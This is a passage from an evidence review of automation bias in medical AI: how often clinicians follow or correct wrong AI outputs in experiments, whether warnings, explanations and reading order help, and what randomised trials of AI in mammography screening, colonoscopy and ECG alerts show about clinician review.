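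Experiments with frequent AI errors overstate the total harm in practice. If radiologists follow 36 percent of wrong suggestions, they make about 11 mistakes per 100 cases this way when 30 percent of suggestions are wrong, but fewer than one when 2 percent are. Pesapane's group acknowledged this and did not present their figures as an estimate of how often bias occurs in screening. But frequent errors probably also make clinicians look better at catching each one, because readers become suspicious after noticing several mistakes. Matzen and colleagues found that volunteers noticed software errors less often as the software became more accurate.

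Planted errors can also fall on easy cases, whereas a good algorithm's own errors tend to fall on hard ones. Without the AI's help, the lung pathologists were right in 28 percent of the readings where the AI was wrong and 85 percent of those where it was right. An experiment that planted errors at random among those cases would probably have found a much higher correction rate than 22 percent. But real software can also make absurd mistakes that any clinician would spot, which would raise the correction rate in practice.

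Low stakes may lead clinicians to miss more AI errors in experiments than they would in practice. Jabbour and colleagues told participants that nine cases would take about 20 minutes and paid them with a $50 gift card. A physician who is responsible for a real patient and liable for mistakes has more reason to check. In hospital, that physician can also order another test, ask a colleague or see how the patient responds to treatment, so errors that would go unnoticed in a written exercise may be caught later. But higher stakes do not guarantee better performance. The radiologists Evans and colleagues studied missed more cancers in their daily work than in the laboratory, where cancer was more common.

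Clinicians in practice also face interruptions and heavy workloads, which most experiments leave out. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of more than 12 minutes per case. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that time pressure did not make participants abandon correct judgements more often after wrong AI advice, but it appeared to make the resulting errors more severe. Counting reversed decisions may therefore understate the harm from overreliance in a busy clinic.

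The choice of reference standard can distort the results in either direction. In the knee X-ray experiment, Baltay and colleagues found that the direction of the students' remaining overreliance depended on how the indeterminate images were classified. Planted errors only partly avoid this uncertainty. When researchers move a mammogram rating by one category, the new rating may be one that some radiologists would have chosen anyway, yet their agreement with it would count as automation bias.

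Short experiments also cannot show what clinicians learn from using the same product for months. They might discover where it fails and correct more of its errors, or come to trust it too much and correct fewer. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 9 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and by 12 points among those who had not. The experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so the small difference may not come from their experience with software.

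## Experiments on warnings, explanations, training and reading order

Special controls rely on labels and training to keep clinicians from trusting a device too much. This works only if the maker provides the right information, the clinician sees it, and it changes what the clinician does when the device is wrong. Most experiments test only the last of these conditions, and the effects are modest. Warnings and case-by-case reliability scores have helped people resist wrong output. Explanations have had mixed results, and forming an opinion before seeing the output has helped less than one might expect.

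### What clinicians can find out about a device

When the software marks nothing on a scan, the radiologist needs to know how often it misses disease in patients like this one. FDA's public summaries provide this information unevenly. DermaSensor's summary breaks results down by skin type and Lunit's gives the share of cancers the software misses, but Fujifilm's does not report radiologists' sensitivity. Three summaries are too few to show how common such gaps are.

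Published studies can leave out practical details too. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a systematic review of software for lung nodules, found that the papers it reviewed barely described how radiologists used the software or why they used it that way. A hospital that wanted to copy the conditions of a successful study would often have to guess how its radiologists had used the software.

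A radiologist who has never opened a device's label gets no benefit from it, even if the label is complete. Experimenters usually display a warning on the screen just before the task, so their results show how a warning can affect people who have seen it.

### Warnings and accuracy figures

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which volunteers played the part of clinicians. They judged whether images of fictional tissue samples contained more dark or light cells, while a simulated AI suggested an answer. The AI was always wrong about the 10 of 60 samples that had one particular mix of colours.

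The first experiment gave 175 university students different information about the AI. Students misclassified 13 percent of the samples on which the AI erred if they had been told that 20 percent of its recommendations were wrong, 20 percent if they had been told that 80 percent were correct, and 29 percent if they had been told nothing. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. Students told that 20 percent were wrong did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI-assisted task, because the uninformed students had come to rely on the AI more.

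All three groups did about equally well on the other samples, so the information did not seem to make students reject correct advice. In terms of the error formula, it raised the correction rate without raising the harmful override rate.

Awareness of the AI's errors was not enough by itself to keep students from following wrong advice. When the students estimated the AI's error rate afterwards, the uninformed group was the most accurate, with an average guess of 22 percent when the actual rate was 17 percent. Yet this group had followed the most wrong advice.

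The second experiment tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, which is closer to the cautions on a device label. The warning cut errors on the affected samples from about 30 to 17 percent among 198 online volunteers while the AI was giving advice. But in the third experiment, with 243 volunteers, people who received both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

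These volunteers did not have to make medical judgements. They could check the AI's advice by comparing two colours, and they did this almost perfectly when the advice was correct. A radiologist who has read the same warning still has to work out which of the software's outputs are wrong, and a single accuracy figure for the product does not help with that.

### Reliability scores for individual cases

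Scoring each case could help clinicians see which cases need closer checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this idea with 72 physicians who had already had AI training. They worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted significant errors in the advice for three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

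Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the aids separately, but the case ratings probably contributed more to the improvement, because the general accuracy figure was the same for sound and unsound advice.

This is encouraging evidence from physicians rather than lay volunteers, but the rating was a second check by other AI systems. Those systems may catch errors planted by researchers more easily than natural ones, which tend to occur in cases that are hard for every model. If they gave a wrong recommendation a green light, physicians might trust that recommendation more than if it had no light.

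A score from the same model that made the prediction offers less protection. Jabbour and colleagues tested a respiratory failure model that gave every prediction as a score from 0 to 100, and wrong scores still misled clinicians.

### Heat maps, citations and written explanations

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88 percent agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians preferred a box around the suspicious area combined with a written report. But across all the types of explanation tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

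It is much less clear whether explanations improve decisions. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two.

The earlier vignette trial by Jabbour's group included an arm with explanations. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), the trial had 457 clinicians, and a biased AI that explained its predictions lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 points. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias. An explanation can expose an error only if it is less convincing when the AI is wrong, and the difference here was evidently too small.

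The format of an explanation also matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists saw one of two kinds of explanation. Those shown the relevant features of the image became more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice than those shown typical examples for comparison. Receptiveness helps only when the advice is right, and RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* warns that physicians may rely too much on AI that points to a specific area of an X-ray. A box around that area shows the radiologist where to check, which may expose a false alarm, but it draws attention away from disease elsewhere in the image.

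Average results can hide this risk. The X-ray readers in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* saw the AI's yes-or-no decision and a heat map colouring the areas that most influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. By those figures, the feedback would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right in more than about 26 percent of cases, which nearly any marketable product would be.

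*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied citations, which let a physician check an answer against its sources. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and judged whether the sources supported it. They could then change their own answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The table covers cases where only the physician or only the AI was right at first.

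| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: physician adopts the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: physician keeps own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians were using the citations sensibly, since the AI was right on 92.9 percent of questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8 percent of the others. But when the AI gave a wrong answer with a source that seemed to support it, about two-thirds of the physicians who had been right gave up their correct answer. The groups are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians already leaning towards the AI's answer may also have judged its sources more generously.

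The calculation used earlier for pathologists can also be done with the published counts here. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and physicians ended up right in 31 of them, a correction rate of 34 percent. They ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right, a harmful override rate of 10 percent. They made 128 errors in total, but would have made 92 if they had accepted every AI answer. Citations did not solve either problem. Physicians kept too many of their own wrong answers when they saw no support for the AI, and gave up too many right answers when they saw support for it.

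Experience seems to help clinicians resist bad explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations, including some written by language models, increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced primary care physicians were less susceptible. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* reports a finding by Gaube's group that less experienced clinicians benefit most from explanations and experts gain no significant benefit. The people who benefit most from explanations may therefore also be the most easily misled by wrong ones.

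### Training

The Pakistani trial showed that AI errors can still mislead physicians whose training covered such errors. Because the trial had no untrained group, it cannot show whether its 20-hour course helped. The trial of reliability scores has the same limitation.

Having clinicians practice on the AI's actual mistakes might work better than general instruction. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, along with an independent first assessment and a pause when the AI conflicts with what the clinician sees at the bedside. The idea is plausible, but the article does not test it.

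A hospital could also provide such practice during daily work by inserting cases with known diagnoses, as Evans and colleagues did, and showing radiologists the software's errors the same day.

### Reading before the output appears

Some labels tell clinicians to look at a case before seeing the software's output, but clinicians who form their own answer first may still abandon it. The breast radiologists in Pesapane's study followed altered suggestions almost as often when they read the case first as when they saw the suggestion first. In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* reported a 7 percent rate of wrong AI advice overturning correct independent assessments.

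The effect of order has also been small when nobody tampered with the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in 70 US physicians diagnosing written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Average scores were 85 percent when the AI went first, 82 percent when the physician went first, and 75 percent without AI. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

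Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI alone scored 87 percent, so anything that made physicians defer to it would tend to raise their scores. A less accurate AI could reverse the result.

The trial also showed that an AI's second opinion may not be independent. Physicians who went first gave their answers to the AI. In 48 percent of a sample of these cases, the AI's list then included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. This problem affects conversational systems but not image software that never receives the radiologist's opinion.

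Some evidence favours reading the scan before seeing the software's marks. Two studies in the review of lung nodule software found that radiologists' sensitivity was about 2 points higher when they read the scan first than when the marks were visible from the start. But reading first lengthened reporting times, while having the marks visible from the start shortened them. Instructions about order are also easy to ignore. Of the 43 physicians whom Everett and colleagues told to answer first, 6 did not always do so, even though they knew they were in a trial.

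Recording the clinician's first opinion also shows what the software changed. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then examining changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Once a hospital knows the correct diagnoses, it could use these records to estimate how often the software misleads its staff.

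### Withholding uncertain output

Software can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, a method called selective prediction. Jabbour and colleagues tested it in their study of 259 clinicians. One group saw all of the model's predictions, and a second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table gives results for the conditions that the model misjudged, as well as for the small share of correct predictions that the researchers withheld on purpose to make the method imperfect.

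| | Clinicians alone | With wrong predictions | With those predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment of patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| No treatment for patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions reduced automation bias overall and removed almost all of the extra overtreatment. But clinicians missed more patients who needed treatment than they did when working alone, and as many as when they saw the model's incorrect predictions. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

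The clinicians could still see the model's predictions for the patient's other conditions. They may have taken the absence of a pneumonia prediction to mean that pneumonia was unlikely, or the visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. They also rated these cases as slightly harder. Clinicians who had never used decision-support software left 13 percentage points more of their patients untreated than when they worked alone, compared with 2 points more for those who had used it. That comparison was exploratory, and differences in medical training may again explain part of it.

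A real product would probably do worse, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to find every wrong prediction. Software in a hospital has to estimate which of its outputs are wrong, so it would show some errors and hide more correct results. Selective prediction could also confuse breast radiologists unless the display made clear whether an unmarked area meant that the software found nothing or that it was unsure.

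### What human factors testing can miss

The same experiment shows why understanding an instruction is a poor guide to following it. Clinicians in the withholding group had to tick a statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment before they could continue. They still undertreated patients. Jabbour and colleagues caution that ticking the statement does not prove that everyone fully understood it. Even so, a human factors test that stopped once clinicians had ticked the statement would have recorded a success.

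Clinicians' own accounts are not reliable evidence either. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites work by Gaube's group in which clinicians reported scepticism about AI advice but still relied on it. The 16 cardiologists who tested Viz HCM showed that they would not use it to make a diagnosis, but this is weaker evidence than watching them reject a convincing false alert.

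Makers could test this directly without a much larger study. Suppose 5 percent of plausible wrong outputs would lead a cardiologist to the wrong decision. If 16 cardiologists each saw one plausible wrong output, there would be a 44 percent chance that none of them made an error. If each saw five, the chance would fall to about 2 percent, or somewhat more if errors clustered in a few people.

A clinician who spots an error may still be unable to do anything about it. Gaube and colleagues treat the ability to recognise a problem and the power to intervene as separate requirements for human oversight. A radiologist may doubt an output but have no time to review the scan again, a problem that better labelling will not fix.

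### Limits on who uses the device, and on whom

A label can reduce errors without making anyone more vigilant if it keeps the device away from people who use it badly and patients for whom it works poorly. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound software called S-Detect. The software's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on the operator, and on average it did not improve the operators' biopsy recommendations. The sample of patients was very small, but the spread suggests that restricting the software to skilled operators could make its output more accurate before anyone reviews it.

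Limits on which patients the software is used for can work in the same way. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, which makes bones break easily. Five or more radiologists disagreed with the software on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them (88 percent). The software had missed a fracture in 52 of those cases and raised a false alarm in the other 24. A label that excluded these children would prevent such errors from reaching a radiologist. The 88 percent figure leaves out any case where most of the radiologists accepted a wrong output, so it doesn't measure how often they corrected the software's errors.

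A hypothetical example shows how much excluding a difficult group of patients could reduce errors. Suppose a device is wrong for 23 percent of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and for 3 percent of the rest, so its overall error rate is 5 percent. If clinicians correct half of its errors and wrongly overturn 2 percent of its correct outputs, the error rate after review is 4.4 percent. Excluding the difficult group lowers this rate to about 3.4 percent for the remaining patients, even though the clinicians are no more careful. The excluded patients benefit only if clinicians working alone are wrong in fewer than 13 percent of their cases, the group's error rate when clinicians review the device's outputs.

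A written restriction depends on people obeying it, but software can enforce some limits itself, for example by checking a patient's age or the quality of an image. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that the software explicitly decline unsuitable inputs. If it declines the whole examination, the clinician has no partial results to misread, unlike the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

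## Randomised trials in patient care

Randomised trials can show whether adding AI to ordinary care improves diagnosis in real patients. In the largest, Swedish radiologists who used AI found more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, and did little more than half as much reading. But nearly every trial, like the makers' reader studies, compares clinicians with and without AI, so a good result does not show how many of the software's errors the clinicians caught. Researchers in Montreal did compare AI alone with AI that a doctor reviewed, and found no clear benefit from the review.

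### Breast screening in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers running the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial wanted to know whether software could identify which mammograms need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

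*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how software called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or less, and two read each one that scored 10. The same 16 radiologists worked on both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

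The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn the marks on only after reading the images. For the riskiest 1 percent of examinations, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could refer any difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

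Hernström and colleagues write that they showed radiologists the scores to create a "beneficial bias", so the trial did not treat the radiologists as independent checkers. Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-scoring mammograms and common among high-scoring ones should raise fewer false alarms on the low-scoring mammograms and miss fewer cancers on the high-scoring ones. The risk is that the low-prevalence effect also leads them to miss cancers in low-scoring mammograms.

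The table combines these screening results with the two-year follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
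| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings, and the small rise in recalls was not statistically significant.

### Why interval cancers matter

The number of cancers found at screening does not show whether screening has improved. Some tumours grow too slowly ever to harm the woman, and finding more of them leads to unnecessary treatment. The number also excludes cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed. Many of these are diagnosed before the next screening, as interval cancers. Subelack and colleagues found that some interval cancers were not visible at screening, but randomisation should make these about equally common in both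 groups. A large difference in interval cancers between the groups would therefore suggest a difference in how well the images were read.

Gommers and colleagues mainly aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent in interval cancers, and they narrowly did so. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. This amounts to about 82 interval cancers with AI against 93 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Lancet's press text, which ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reproduces, presents it as an established reduction.

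The sensitivity figures that Gommers and colleagues report for the trial also need careful interpretation. They match the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. If AI-supported screening had found its 338 cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8 to 78.4 percent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared, and the rest of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced at the next screening or never.

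The types of cancer found are partly reassuring. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, and AI-supported screening detected 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. If the software mostly brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screening. The researchers plan to study this.

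### What the Swedish radiologists did with the flags

MASAI provides some evidence that radiologists reject false alarms. The software put 655 examinations in its extra-high-risk category, and radiologists recalled only 38.9 percent of these women, dismissing about 400 flags. Even if all 82 women with interval cancers had been among those 400, the other 318 flags would have been for women who had no cancer diagnosed during follow-up. Hernström and colleagues reasonably conclude that the radiologist's final decision helped keep recalls down.

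It is harder to tell how well radiologists found cancers that the software scored low. That would require the scores of the 82 interval cancers and the number that were visible on the screening images. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto that the team is reviewing those images (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*; the headline reverses the interval-cancer result).

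The overall comparison also cannot isolate the effect of review. The AI group had fewer readers, who saw scores and marks and received a special instruction about recalls. Any of these differences could have changed the result. Lång's team plans to separate some of them by running the same software on the control group's mammograms, which would show how radiologists handle low-scoring and high-scoring mammograms when they cannot see the score.

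The way radiologists used the AI may also have changed during the trial. Cancer detection was about 20 percent higher with AI among the first 80,000 women, and 29 percent higher by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the software, and perhaps trusting it more as they saw the results for women they had recalled. This feedback did not include the cancers they missed.

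### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes suspicious growths, called polyps. CADe software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether the box contains a real polyp and whether to remove it. The main targets are adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

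On average, AI software helps doctors find more adenomas during colonoscopy. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials by Soleymanjahi and colleagues, in which the adenoma detection rate rose from 36.7 to 44.7 percent with the software. Some of the trials gave each patient two colonoscopies in a row to find adenomas missed the first time. In those trials, doctors missed 35.3 percent of adenomas without the software and still missed 16.1 percent with it. These figures exclude any adenoma that both examinations missed.

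Individual trials vary a good deal. Seager, Sharp and colleagues (2024) tested the GI Genius in England with funding from Medtronic, which sells it (*Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius*). Leggett, Plowman and colleagues (2026) recruited mostly in community clinics (*Computer-aided polyp detection multicenter international randomized controlled study*). Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) worked in four Taiwanese hospitals whose doctors already found many adenomas (*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*). *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a trial by experienced doctors at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada.

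| Trial | Patients | Adenomas per colonoscopy with software | Without software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seager and colleagues | 2,032 | 1.56 | 1.21 |
| Leggett and colleagues | 1,407 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1,356 | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* | 497 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The last trial found no significant difference in detection rates, which were 38.4 percent with the software and 37.7 percent without it. Leggett's and Hsu's groups saw increases of 4 and 5 percentage points, but these were not statistically significant either.

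Skill may explain some of the variation, because the software can add little for doctors who already find most adenomas. In Taiwan, the detection rate of less experienced doctors rose from 47.9 to 58.0 percent, while senior doctors had no significant gain. Leggett and colleagues found a significant benefit only in the community clinics, though they looked for that difference after the trial had ended.

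The extra adenomas are mostly tiny. Hsu and colleagues found almost no difference in advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer (0.26 per colonoscopy with the software and 0.24 without it). More patients qualified for a repeat colonoscopy in three to five years with the software (10.4 percent) than without it (7.2 percent). The American Gastroenterological Association therefore makes no recommendation for or against the software. In *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, it rates the certainty of the evidence on cancer cases and deaths as very low.

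These trials give only indirect evidence about clinician review. The Taiwanese doctors removed harmless polyps at nearly the same rate with the software as without it (4.6 and 4.1 percent). Hsu and colleagues infer from this that the doctors could tell false alerts from real polyps. But removal rates do not show how many correct alerts the doctors dismissed, because a polyp left in the bowel never reaches a pathologist. A trial also could not test this kind of software entirely on its own, because someone has to steer the camera.

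### Heart tracings and hospital alerts

Few trials of diagnostic AI measure deaths, but one ECG trial did. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, it randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. Software read each patient's ECG and estimated the risk of death. In the intervention group, the physician received the software's report, and a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3 percent of the control group. The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

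Unlike a circled spot on an X-ray, a warning that a patient may die does not identify what is wrong, and the physician cannot confirm it by looking at the ECG again. The patient benefits only if the physician finds something to treat. The trial therefore tests whether a warning prompts useful care, and it cannot separate the effect of good warnings from that of physicians' good judgement about which ones to act on. The same physicians treated both groups, so they may have become more alert with control patients too, which would make the measured benefit too small.

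Other alerts have had much less effect. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, classed 74.1 percent as favourable. Among the 14 trials of prediction and decision support, the four without a clear benefit often used alerts that interrupted clinicians and required a response. In a trial by Wright and colleagues, the software identified many more diagnoses that might be missing from patients' records than standard practice did, but clinicians accepted few of the alerts, and the quality of care did not measurably improve. Clinicians may have rejected correct alerts, or many alerts may not have been worth acting on.

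### AI alone against AI with review

To measure what review adds, researchers would have to use the same software in two groups of patients, treating its output as the final diagnosis in one and letting a clinician overrule it in the other. Comparing the error rates would show whether clinicians remove more errors than they add. Such a trial would face an ethical obstacle, because few doctors would let a patient who might have cancer be sent home on the software's output alone.

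*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Versus AI Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (Djinbachian et al., 2024) avoided the problem by studying a low-risk decision and checking every answer against pathology. The trial covered polyps of 5 millimetres or less, which doctors usually send to a laboratory. A reliable diagnosis from the camera image could make that unnecessary. The researchers randomised 467 patients at one hospital. In one group the software classified the polyps without human input, and in the other the doctor made the diagnosis after seeing the software's answer.

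| | AI alone | Doctor after seeing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 158 | 179 |
| Correct diagnoses | 77.2% | 72.1% |
| Sensitivity for adenomas | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Specificity for adenomas | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| Correct date for next colonoscopy | 91.5% | 82.1% |

Based on the published confidence intervals, the true difference in correct diagnoses could be anywhere from about 5 points in favour of review to 15 points against it. Only the last row, where "correct" means that the recommended date matched the one based on pathology, shows a statistically significant difference. MDedge's *Autonomous AI Outperforms Humans in Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* quotes the researchers as saying that human intervention "could lead to worse outcomes". Fujifilm funded the trial but had no part in its design or analysis.

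Rex, in *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, argues that the software's advantage in that last row is an artefact. The doctors were allowed to diagnose sessile serrated lesions, a different type of precancerous polyp, although nobody can accurately recognise them at this size and no software attempts it. The doctors were therefore marked down for wrong guesses that the software could not make. The adenoma results support Rex's reading, because both the doctors and the software could diagnose adenomas and review made almost no difference to the figures.

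The trial cannot show whether the doctors accepted nearly all of the software's answers or corrected many of them and introduced as many errors of their own. The software misdiagnosed nearly a quarter of the polyps, so the result does not justify using it alone. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* similarly warns that matching a mediocre comparator does not show that software is safe enough.

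In breast screening, the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD came close to the same comparison by applying different reading strategies to the same women. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI plus one radiologist found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2 percent fewer. Having a radiologist read every mammogram therefore found about 6 percent more cancers than AI alone. Even under "AI alone", though, two radiologists discussed the cases that the software flagged, with its output in front of them, according to Hernström and colleagues. The comparison therefore shows the value of a person searching the mammograms that the software did not flag, which is the part of review that other trials leave most uncertain.

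In a Spanish trial, Esperanza Elías-Cabot's group applied two screening strategies to 31,301 women, according to cancer.fr. One was standard double reading. In the other, software passed low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist looking at them. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists did not have to read about two-thirds of the examinations. The second strategy found 15 percent more cancers and recalled nearly 15 percent more women. But radiologists had AI help with the remaining third, and extra cancers found there could mask cancers the software missed in the mammograms it passed. The better test of clinician review is how many cancers the standard readers found among the mammograms the software had passed.

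### One reader instead of two

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the software could not reduce radiologists' work mainly by removing second readings, as it did in MASAI. It could increase cancer detection more than it did in MASAI, because a radiologist working alone probably misses more cancers than a pair does. But the Swedish women with the highest scores still had two readers, and a radiologist in doubt could consult two colleagues. A US clinic that bought the same software would not automatically get either safeguard.

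There is less evidence on single reading, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a non-randomised study in South Korea's national programme, which uses single reading. With AI support, detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found only two US studies in which a single radiologist read with the software's marks on screen. Their combined estimate is 31 percent more cancers found, but the confidence interval runs from 10 percent fewer to 91 percent more.

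MASAI used standard mammograms with two views of each breast, whereas many US clinics use tomosynthesis, which builds a 3D picture from a series of X-rays. Mathur, McNally and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, note that few studies have tested AI on tomosynthesis in real-world settings. Tomosynthesis gives the radiologist many more images to search in each examination, so an examination the AI has not marked takes more work to check.

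The Swedish radiologists were also unusually experienced, with 11 of the 16 reading more than 5,000 examinations a year, and they recalled only about 2 percent of women, a low rate by international standards. Radiologists who already recall more women might accept more of the software's false flags, so their false-positive rate could rise even though the rate in MASAI did not change.

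## Records from AI in routine use

Trials rely on doctors and hospitals that agreed to follow a protocol. Records from ordinary practice can show whether the same benefits appear elsewhere, although it is harder to tell what caused a change without random assignment. Few of these records show what clinicians did when the software was wrong.

### The first mammography software

The FDA approved the first CADe software for mammograms in 1998, after promising studies on sets of test mammograms. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payments for the software in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74 percent of screening mammograms in Medicare patients.

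Two large studies then found no improvement in accuracy. Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002, and compared results before and after seven of the facilities adopted the software. Lehman and colleagues (2015) examined digital mammograms read between 2003 and 2009, and compared 495,818 that radiologists read with the software to 129,807 that they read without it.

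| | Fenton: before | Fenton: after | Lehman: without | Lehman: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Mammograms leading to recall | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At Fenton's seven facilities, biopsies rose by about 20 percent, but radiologists found almost no additional cancers. Sensitivity rose, but this could easily be due to chance because only 156 women had cancer after the facilities adopted the software. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised in NEJM Clinician, suggested less harm. Specificity fell from 91.9 to 91.4 percent at facilities that adopted the software, and sensitivity did not change.

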